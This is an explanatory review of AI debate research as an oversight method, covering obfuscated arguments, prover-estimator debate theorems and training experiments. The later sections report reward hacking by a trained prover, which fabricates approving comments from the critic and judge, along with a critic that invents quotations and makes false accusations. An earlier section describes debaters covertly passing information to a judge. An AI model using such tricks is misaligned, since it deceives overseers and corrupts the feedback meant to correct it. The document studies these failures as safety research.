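Barnes and Christiano built obfuscated arguments for several of their physics questions, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could build one for every question they had been studying. At the early branches, nothing indicated which half contained the mistake, and the only obvious way to find it was to check every step.

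They also drew out honest arguments for comparison. One had around 30 steps when they had written out less than half of it. The debaters gave probabilities for their claims, and on the steps simple enough to judge, the largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%.

The gap between a 96% and a 99.9% chance that a step is true is small for a judge to rule on, but it matters a great deal to the conclusion. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each has a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 29%. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. The bar was so high partly because they used a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities and punishes overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and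 the other says 96%. Under a logarithmic version of such a rule, a judge should expect the honest debater to score better only if the judge's own probability is above about 98.9%, and few laypeople can be that sure of a statement about buoyancy.

These examples are good evidence that obfuscated arguments are possible in ordinary language, which was the new part of the finding. Researchers had known for years that debate could fail when the best play takes too much computation. There is weaker evidence that such arguments are common or that they would beat a careful opponent. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can do this. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that someone could get good at making them with practice, but they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

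Later work often treats the point as better established. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 experiments and think it is likely in some settings. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists it as the main way debate might fail. The argument about the pipes did come up during play, but the OpenAI team built the physics examples deliberately to show the problem. Training a model to win debates would reward it for finding such arguments, though, and the model could practise far more than the team did.

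### What debaters with limited computation can establish

The PSPACE theorem for debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano's group had used cross-examination to extend it to a larger class, NEXP, in which the proof of an answer may be exponentially long. Nobody expected real debaters to have such power, but researchers hoped that a model could use compact, learned ways of thinking to find its way through a huge argument and show the judge only the parts that mattered.

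Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computation, the judge can essentially trust only what someone could verify with the same amount of computation. In complexity theory terms, polynomial-time debaters can establish only conclusions in MA (Merlin–Arthur), the class of problems where a polynomial-time verifier that may use randomness can check a single written proof.

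Both debaters can write out an argument within this limit in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could then read every line. Debate could still save the judge some work, since the opponent can point to one bad line in a complete proof. It could also handle arguments too long for an unaided person to check. But the arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to hold despite a few errors, and Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

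People have the same trouble. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they could not, in any reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. They use concepts the layperson lacks, and they trust those concepts from experience. A physicist who has solved many problems of a certain kind may know, from experience alone, that they are easier to get right by thinking about energy than by adding up forces.

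In her interview with Filan, Barnes described what would happen if a model tried to defend a rule of thumb like this in a debate. It could claim that the rule had worked well on both halves of its training examples, and invite the opponent to contest one. But a model doesn't keep a record of how a rule did on each example, so neither debater would know which half to contest, and the justification for the rule would also be too large for anyone to search.

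Barnes thought this made debate much less powerful than the team had hoped. The group turned to imitative generalisation, which would have people judge the learned rules directly. Suppose a model has to name dog breeds, and every husky in its training photographs is standing in snow. The rule "if there is snow, it's a husky" fits the photographs perfectly, but a person who has never heard of huskies would still find it less plausible than a rule about fur and ears. The method looks for written rules that fit the examples and also seem reasonable to people. Barnes said nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work, mainly because rules that people can read are much harder to optimise than a neural network.

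### Can the honest debater show that the flaw is hard to find?

An honest debater who can't find the flaw could instead tell the judge that this type of argument could easily hide a mistake, while a mistake in their own argument would have been found. This would probably work in the factoring example. In physics it depends on the judge accepting the debater's sense of what a good argument looks like. Barnes said that in a debate about mechanics she might find an obfuscated argument "a bit fishy", because arguments from energy tend to be simpler. In quantum physics, which she didn't know, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and most judges would be in that position on most subjects.

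Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on many steps all being correct, but the same can be true of honest arguments. Obfuscated arguments also don't reflect how the debater came to believe the conclusion, but neither does the argument that an honest expert has to construct for the judge after reaching an answer by intuition.

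*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, explores a way to test the claim instead of arguing about it. In its version of the factoring debate, the dishonest debater divides all the numbers up to the one in question into many ranges and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. At most two of these claims are false. The honest debater then does the following:

1. They choose two large primes in secret and multiply them.
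2. They show the product to a fresh copy of the dishonest debater, one that hasn't seen the debate, and ask whether there is a factor in a particular range.
3. If the copy says no and there is one, the honest debater can prove it, because they chose the primes.
4. If the copy says it doesn't know, it has admitted that it can't answer questions of this kind, which casts doubt on its confident claims in the debate.

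For this to work, the honest debater must be able to produce problems with a secret solution, and the copy must be unable to tell them from the problems in real debates. Neither is possible in general. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only practical way to get a particular output is to try one input after another. It is easy to prepare a problem along with its solution if any output will do, because the debater can pick an input and compute the output from it. But if a debate depends on finding an input that gives a prescribed output, nobody can prepare a similar problem and its solution without a lot of computation.

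A reader of the post also objected that a debater who doesn't know the factors of the new number can say so, and that an honest "I don't know" about one number proves nothing about another. The reply was that the two problems would have to be of related difficulty, and that nobody knew how to state that requirement usefully.

Barnes was somewhat more hopeful in her comment on the post. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps, which is easy with factors but may often be hard in other subjects, and people may be able to tell that it is hard. She suggested trying to write an obfuscated argument against a primality test to see what makes it difficult.

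In many tasks the problem is mild. An honest debater with more time would find the flaw, so a judge could give one side extra computation and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't help with factoring, where a long search usually leaves the debater knowing no more than at the start.

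## Prover-estimator debate as an answer to hidden flaws

An obfuscated argument works because nobody writes most of it down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument. That is often impractical, so in 2025 the same three researchers returned to splitting claims into parts. Their new method, prover-estimator debate, gives the opponent the easier job of estimating how likely each part is to be true.

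### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate gets its name from the limits on both sides. The debaters have to work in polynomial time, and the judge has far less time than that. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The first debater carries out the task and writes down every step.
2. The second debater either accepts the result or names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

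An honest opponent can carry out the same task, compare its record with the dishonest debater's and name the first step where they differ. This takes about as much computation as the task itself, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however many steps the task has.

People don't always give the same answer to a question, so another version uses probabilities. Suppose a model has to review the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would see such a flaw in it. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a group of people, and the model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

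The method works only if the conclusion does not depend too heavily on small shifts in people's answers. The 2023 paper measures this dependence with a number K. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than Kδ. The number of human ratings grows with K², and K can be roughly as large as the number of steps, so the method saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version would have to use far fewer, which would weaken the guarantee.

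The main drawback is that the debater has to write out the whole argument. In their later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. It would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection a reviewer could raise. Such arguments quickly get long. If each claim splits into 10 parts, the debater has to write a million pieces after six levels. The debater also can't write out an argument for conclusions it knows only from long experience.

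A debater that wins honestly still has some freedom, because the judge tolerates small errors in the predicted probabilities. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) calculated how a debater could use that tolerance to pass on information about an unrelated question. In their model, small shifts in the predictions don't change who wins, but the total information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A correct verdict therefore doesn't limit what else the judge may learn from the debate.

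### One round with an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in June 2025. In July 2026 they issued a corrected version with three new co-authors, who had found an error in the main theorem. In the corrected protocol, the prover begins by answering a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The prover then says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. Each round goes as follows:

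1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule for combining them, such as counting the claim as true if most of the subclaims are true.
2. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false.
3. A program draws one combination at random from this distribution and applies the rule. It compares the result (1 for true, 0 for false) with the probability that the estimator had already given the claim. The prover gains the difference if it had named the direction of the error correctly, and loses it if it had named the wrong one. The estimator's reward is always the opposite.
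4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that subclaim.

At the end, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the program scores the estimator's probability against that verdict in the same way.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 30%, but its distribution over the subclaims implies a probability of 80%. A prover that said 30% was too low gains 0.5 on average. An estimator that is wrong about a claim can either contradict itself like this and be penalized immediately, or stay consistent by giving wrong probabilities for the subclaims, which the prover can then challenge.

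### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with four subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither side knows which. In the older kind of debate, the opponent must choose one subclaim to attack, and picks the false one a quarter of the time. If the prover then splits the false subclaim into four more and hides the flaw equally well, the opponent finds it in only one of 16 debates.

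The estimator can avoid choosing by giving a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations with exactly one false subclaim, which makes each subclaim true with probability 3/4. Under this distribution the main claim is certainly false, which matches the estimator's initial estimate, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison.

The prover now picks a subclaim, which is probably a true one. If it is, the estimate of 3/4 is too low by 1/4, and that is the most the prover can gain by saying so. But one time in four it has picked the false subclaim, and then it loses 3/4. Over many debates the gains and losses cancel exactly. If the prover splits the subclaim into four again, the estimator gives each new piece a probability of 15/16. The prover can then gain at most 1/16, and it still averages zero. (These figures leave out the weights that the protocol puts on each round.)

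The estimator did not have to locate the flaw and needed almost no computation. The prover could have exploited the estimator's uncertainty only if it had more information than the estimator, which it does not have in an obfuscated argument.

### How far small errors spread

An honest prover does know more, and it can use that knowledge against a dishonest estimator. Suppose the main claim and all four of its subclaims are true, but the estimator calls the main claim false and assigns each subclaim a probability of 3/4. The prover can pick any subclaim, say "too low" and gain 1/4 for certain. But if the main claim depends on 100 subclaims all being true, the estimator could assign each one 99%, and the honest prover would gain only 1/100.

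Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this weakness with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the combining rule gives the wrong result with probability at most ρε. When ρ is low, small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the whole argument.

In the example where two thirds of the published studies support a claim, at least a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong to overturn the majority. If the estimator gives each of them at most a 1% chance of being wrong, then on average at most 1% of them are wrong, so the chance that a quarter or more are wrong is at most 4%. For this argument, ρ is 4. For a conjunction, meaning a claim that is true only if all q subclaims are true, ρ is q. The estimator can choose a distribution in which at most one subclaim is ever wrong, so the chances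 add up. With thirty subclaims that each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is then wrong 30% of the time.

The smallest ρ that works equals a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. A weight of zero or more goes to each set of subclaims whose answers, if all flipped together, would change the result. The sets containing any one subclaim can have a total weight of at most 1, and ρ is the largest possible sum of all the weights. For example, if 8 of 12 studies support the claim, flipping any two of the 8 removes the majority. There are 28 such pairs and each study belongs to 7 of them, so the best choice is a weight of 1/7 per pair, for a total of 4. In a conjunction, each subclaim forms its own set with a weight of 1, so the total is q.

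The protocol also multiplies the rewards by ρ from one round to the next. Suppose ρ = 4 and there is a single split. At the start, a program draws an answer using the estimator's first probability, and the prover earns 1/16 if that answer matches its own. The comparison after the split has a weight of 1/4, and the person's verdict at the end has a weight of 1. If the estimator rejects a true claim, it avoids losing the initial 1/16 but loses more later. If it then accepts all the subclaims as true, it contradicts itself and loses 1/4. If it stays consistent, its probability for at least one subclaim must be off by 1/4 or more, because the argument is stable. The honest prover picks that subclaim and gains at least 1/4 when the person judges it.

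### The error in the 2025 version

The 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities. The estimator went through the subclaims in order, giving each a probability that could depend on the outcomes of earlier ones. An argument counted as stable if changing all of these probabilities by less than ε changed the result by less than ρε, with ρ below 1. Errors would then shrink as they passed from the subclaims to the claim.

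An estimator can still make large errors that depend on unlikely events. Suppose five subclaims are all true and the majority decides. If the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time under its estimates. But it could instead assign a 10% chance to all five being false together. Each subclaim still has a marginal probability of 90% (its probability regardless of the others), so the prover can gain no more than before by picking one. The majority is now wrong 10% of the time, though. If the estimator allows subclaims to be false only in groups of exactly three, it can raise this to about 17% without changing any marginal probability.

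These distributions have badly wrong conditional probabilities. If the first of the five subclaims comes out false, the estimator that links them all assigns probability 1 to the second being false too. But the old definition covered only estimators whose conditional errors were all small, so it gave no protection here. In 90% of draws, the first subclaim comes out true and the error is never exposed to the prover.

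In the corrected version, the estimator states its whole joint distribution, the honest prover looks for the subclaim with the largest marginal error, and stability limits the effect of small marginal errors. This requirement is much stricter. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose outcome depends on its subclaims, so at best, errors don't grow.

### What the theorem guarantees

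Theorem 6.1 in the corrected version has two parts, for a debate with d levels of splitting:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, on nearly all questions, a prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable. Then there is an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does and however much computation it has.
- **Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an error term that shrinks as the estimator gets more computation.

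With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover earns a reward of at least 1/256, while a prover that answers correctly 60% of the time earns at most 0.6/256 + η. Training the prover for reward therefore pushes it towards correct answers, as long as η is small compared with the difference of 0.4/256.

Soundness doesn't require stability, so a prover gains nothing by using an unstable argument for a false claim. This is an advantage over the older protocols. When stability fails, a true claim usually scores too low, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let false claims through.

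Theorem 6.2 sets η to ε/ρ^(d+1) and applies the result to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to its strategy first. Near such an equilibrium, the prover is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of the questions. For ε = 0.01, that is less than 5%.

Both theorems concern averages, so they allow a prover to be wrong on some questions every time, and they don't guarantee that the judge can tell who was right in a given debate.

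### How much computation the estimator needs

In simple cases the estimator can just spread its doubt evenly. In general it needs probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth. The proof builds them step by step, starting by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If some test that uses the prover can still distinguish the estimator's answers from the true ones on average, the procedure adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test, then looks for another. It can only need a limited number of adjustments, which gives a limit on the estimator's size:

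size ≤ constant × q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

Here n is the length of the question in bits, and at each step the estimator may consult a copy of the prover. Substituting the η of Theorem 6.2 gives

size ≤ constant × q · 2^(3q) · n · d² · ρ^(2(d+1)) / ε².

Each extra subclaim multiplies the bound by more than 8, and each extra level by more than ρ². The table leaves out the constant and the factor n, and uses ε = 0.01.

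| Combining rule | Subclaims (q) | ρ | Levels (d) | Bound on the estimator | Pieces in the full argument | Honest prover's minimum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 4 | 4 | 3 | 10¹⁴ | 64 | 1/256 |
| Majority, 8 of 12 true | 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1,728 | 1/256 |
| Majority, 8 of 12 true | 12 | 4 | 4 | 10²³ | 20,736 | 1/1,024 |
| All must be true | 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1,728 | 1/20,736 |

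These upper bounds show that an estimator of that size would be enough, but a far smaller one may do, as with the four subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the estimator ever needs to be large. But for debates of this size, the theorem doesn't show that estimating takes less computation than reading the whole argument. The bound grows more slowly with depth than the full argument only if q is larger than ρ². With ρ = 4, that means at least 17 subclaims, for which 2^(3q) is more than 2 × 10¹⁵. A stable argument usually relies on many overlapping pieces of evidence, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of pieces.

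The protocol saves much more human effort. A person judges one subclaim per debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training would need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. In the second row of the table, that is about 64 human judgements, compared with 1,728 for checking every piece.

Nobody can run the procedure in the proof, because it requires the true answers at every step. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that ordinary training would find one.

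### Why long chains of true steps earn so little

A correct mathematical proof is a conjunction, since one false step can ruin it. Suppose an honest prover splits a 1,024-step proof in half at each of ten levels. Then q and ρ are both 2, and the prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. If it instead splits the proof into 32 parts at each of two levels, the guaranteed reward falls to 1/32,768. An argument split the same way but with ρ = 4 at both levels would guarantee 1/64.

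A prover with a false claim has an expected reward of about zero. As chains get longer, an honest prover that can argue only through such chains gets nearly the same reward, even though every one of its steps is true. Training would then need about as many debates as there are steps, which makes the protocol no more efficient than having an opponent pick steps at random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a formal proof checker for mathematical subclaims and debate for less exact ones. Many scientific conclusions already depend on more than one source of evidence, and reviewers of medical research routinely test whether leaving out a single study changes the result.

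The 2025 version also included a way to make an argument stable. If a claim has enough independent pieces of evidence, a majority vote among them can be right even if a few of them are wrong. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. Ten news reports based on the same press release look like ten sources, but they will all be wrong if the press release is wrong. Soundness doesn't depend on stability itself, but when the debaters use voting to create it, a false belief that the evidence is independent can let a false claim through.

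### A simpler protocol and a lower limit

In October 2026 Brown-Cohen and the three new co-authors published a protocol that needs no estimator (Li et al.). The prover states an answer to every subclaim. The opponent calculates ρ for this argument, and the prover loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, favouring the ones the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues until a person judges a single claim.

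Suppose the prover says that 8 of 12 studies support its claim. The opponent picks one of the 8 uniformly at random. If the claim is false, at least two of those 8 answers must be false, so the opponent picks a false one with a probability of at least 1/4. Over three levels, it catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64 per debate. An honest prover never loses, so a single loss shows that the prover lied, and about 293 debates give a 99% chance of catching a lie.

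The opponent only has to understand how the argument fits together, not whether any subclaim is true. Honesty is also the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does, while prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average and for an estimator that responds to a particular prover. Both protocols can handle the same arguments, so it is hard to see a remaining theoretical reason to prefer the estimator.

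Neither avoids the problem with long chains. The limit that Li and colleagues proved for conjunctions is a special case of a more general result. If every level of an argument has a ρ of at least a given size, any method of checking the argument needs at least about ρ^d human judgements. This result assumes that a method can get information about human judgement only by asking questions, as does all earlier theoretical work on debate.

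If prover-estimator debate works mainly because the arguments are stable, a second debater may not be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues constructed proofs with a single prover for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. A verifier facing a prover with limited computing power needs only about 1/ε human judgements. Any one-step argument this robust also has a ρ of at most about 1/ε. But their method requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance, whereas debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go. They also cite an earlier proof that no such method works for every computation that consults human judgement, because in an unstable one the verifier would have to check every answer.

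### How much the result changes

Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the 2025 version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it "should be a substantial update" about whether convincing but flawed arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked why. He wondered whether Barnes had always known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, in which case the result might still be news to most people, or whether she thought the estimator needed too much computation to matter in practice. Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument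 that might be obfuscated, but doing so also discards honest arguments that look the same.

Barnes seems to be right on this point. She noted that the 2025 definition ruled out arguments in which errors can add up, such as the honest physics arguments from 2020, because it required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. The 2026 definition allows these arguments, but their reward is so low that the change makes little practical difference. The theorem adds a precise account of which honest arguments can win, and it shows that an opponent can keep a liar's reward low without finding the flaw.

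Barnes saw two reasons for hope that didn't depend on the theorem. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build or because honest debaters usually have a compact and stable argument. She thought it plausible that the people in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second was that someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters would know where any flaw was, as they would with the primality proof in the factoring debate.

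Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment, and said that later experiments on debate and similar methods had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". If so, the fact that few of them reported obfuscated arguments is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Barnes wanted experiments with well-informed, trained judges and a demanding standard, such as reaching the right answer very reliably. She argued that researchers who only want to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, and so end up using cheap and shallow ones.

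The discussion also brought out two assumptions. A reader asked what would happen if only the prover knew where the flaw was. Irving answered that the prover and estimator must have the same knowledge, for instance because they are copies of one model and the estimator can read the prover's reasoning. The guarantee fails against a stronger or very different prover. Charlie Steiner suggested that people might systematically rate positive-sounding claims as more probable. The prover writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so it could steer the debate towards those mistakes. Irving called this a big issue. Some protocols may withstand certain kinds of bias, but debate is a shortcut for a much longer process of human judgement, so it may give the wrong answer if that process would.

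### The first attempt to train it

The first experiment came a year later. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter language model, as prover and estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading tests on passages of several thousand words. The prover defended a proposed answer by splitting it into subclaims. Two larger commercial models replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

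Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, so the prover had at most about 20 updates. This follows the theorists' advice to let the estimator adapt to each new version of the prover. But Guan and Hou changed the estimator's reward. They trained it to match the judge's labels, using the squared difference between its probability and the label (the Brier score), instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward.

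Training had very little effect. The estimator's score fluctuated between iterations, with perhaps slightly fewer extreme values than in a run without training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Runs with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave similar results, with rewards near zero. The largest run took four days for 120 iterations.

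Guan and Hou published one debate from the 3-billion-parameter run. The prover's first subclaim doesn't represent the main claim, and the next isn't directly connected to the first. The estimator's probabilities are all close to 50%, although its prompt included the passage.

According to the abstract, the models converge to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or carry no information. The measurements better support a simpler explanation, that the prover hardly learned anything. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. They also describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but the larger models had the same noisy labels and incoherent subclaims, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

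The experiment is a very weak test of the theorem. The completeness guarantee applies to a prover that can answer all its subclaims and has a stable way of splitting the claim, but this prover often couldn't produce relevant subclaims. A prover that has the right answers should easily beat an estimator that always outputs 50%, so the low rewards may mean that this prover lacked them, or that 20 updates were too few for it to learn to use them. The commercial models add another source of error. The theorem assumes that the final verdict is reliable, but Guan and Hou found that the rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

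The experiment is more informative about training. The theorem describes an equilibrium, and Guan and Hou saw no sign that their models were approaching one. This counts against the hope that the incentives would be enough by themselves, though a model this small might have failed under any protocol. Guan and Hou don't regard their results as a refutation.

They also did not test obfuscation. Their debates were short and had no planted flaws, and they did not measure how well the prover hid its mistakes. They plan to first get reliable labels, then collect coherent subclaims and train the estimator on them before any debate begins. They would try deep arguments with a hidden flaw only once the prover and estimator can learn together.

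## Weak judges that are never retrained, with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a much larger test of a simpler kind of debate, in which a prover writes one solution and a critic makes one objection. They trained a language model on maths problems, using as the reward only the verdicts of a weaker model, which they never retrained. Without a critic, this judge soon began to accept more wrong answers, and the prover's accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic, but the critic also learned to manipulate it, and the method worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

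In one earlier study of trained debaters, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), each debater had to defend an assigned answer to a multiple-choice reading question. Such training can improve the arguments but not the answers. Kenton and colleagues let the prover choose its own answer, so they could measure whether it was right more often after training.

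### One model in two roles

The prover came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model. The problems resembled those in AIME. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The prover started slightly below that accuracy but soon surpassed it.

A debate has four steps:

1. The prover reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
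2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique. It is the same model as the prover with a different prompt.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The prover's reward is the share of the eight votes that accept its answer, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes accept the answer, the prover earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

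The baseline leaves out the critic, so the judge sees only the problem and the solution. In both versions, the researchers used the known answers only to measure how often the prover and the judge were right, not for the reward. They also trained a third version with the known answers as the reward, to estimate the best result they could expect.

### What the prover learned without a critic

Without a critic, the prover's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's verdicts also had less and less to do with the truth. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

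MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84%, and its MCC is 0.61. If it later accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 72% and its MCC to 0.20. Accuracy understates much of the decline because a judge that accepted every answer would be right 70% of the time.

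One published example shows how the prover did it. A boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in that order during the day, and the secretary always types the letter on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? According to the solution, any of the first seven letters may still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and letter 9 then arrives and is typed first.

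However, the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704. The solution omits these cases. It then includes made-up comments from the critic and the judge, although this run had no critic. In these comments, the critic finds no flaws, and one comment reads "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The real judge accepted the answer, but wrongly described the solution as putting letter 9 last instead of first.

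By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the prover's solutions impersonated the critic or the judge, and by 60% of the way through, nearly all did. The prover also took unjustified shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Its parameters had not changed, so something in the solutions must have led it to check less.

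These tricks carried over easily to new problems. The gap between the rewards on training problems and unseen ones was much smaller with the judge than with the known answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge is similar on every problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the training reward rose even faster.

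They also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic, and both did worse than the baseline. When the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, the prover learned to exploit it faster. Singh and colleagues had found comparisons helpful, but they trained their verifier on test results. When the prover had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

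### What the critic changed

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed roughly stable for much longer. The prover's accuracy rose until about 40% of the way through training and then levelled off instead of falling. Its peak accuracy on the test problems was 74.74%, compared with 72.63% without a critic and 77.30% with the known answers as the reward. The critic therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

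of the gap.

The 45% is a rough figure, because both differences are small and there was only one run with the known answers. The share would have been 37% if that run had peaked one percentage point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. There were three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

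The absence of a decline matters more, because a developer can find the peak only by comparing the prover's answers with known ones. On tasks without known answers, the reward would keep rising and the developer would have no obvious reason to stop. With the baseline, the developer could easily end up with a model well below 72.63% accuracy, whereas with the critic they could stop at almost any point after accuracy levelled off.

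The critic sometimes worked as intended. In one debate, the prover had to find the smallest possible value of a product. It showed that a sum could not be below about 3.62, assumed that the sum could equal 3.62, and got a minimum of about 15.86. The critic explained that no allowed numbers give that sum. The judge confirmed this and rejected the answer, which was less than 1% below the true minimum of about 15.97. In another debate, the critic attacked a correct solution over its treatment of a special case, but the judge reworked the solution and accepted it.

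The critic often objected to ambiguous wording, for example whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These objections occasionally won it a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training the critic often agreed with the prover, but later it almost never did. Some runs used a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and others told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Both critics ended up behaving the same way because they got the same reward.

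### A weaker judge and a second chance for the prover

Kenton and colleagues then turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to be able to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the prover quickly exploited this weakened judge. A critique slowed the exploitation, and letting the prover answer the critique slowed it further. With this rebuttal, the weakened judge produced a prover almost as accurate as the normal judge did without a rebuttal. In early tests, adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

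With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This is plausible because the prover can still learn something from a noisy judge as long as correct answers get more votes on average.

In the debates, the critic invented quotations, falsely accused the prover of misreading the problem and used capital letters for emphasis, and the weakened judge often believed it. The prover also used capitals and made accusations in its rebuttals. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both sides.

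### When the prompt tells a model to mislead

In another test, the prover was prompted to solve the problem correctly in private, then write a convincing solution with a hidden error and a wrong answer. This instruction is similar to the one OpenAI gave its sneaky prover, but OpenAI also rewarded wrong answers, while the reward in this test still came only from the judge's votes.

At first the prover obeyed the instruction to give a wrong answer, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In a run with the weakened judge and no critic, the prover learned to ignore the instruction after about 20% of the training. In each version, it eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues think that solving the problem was the easier way to win.

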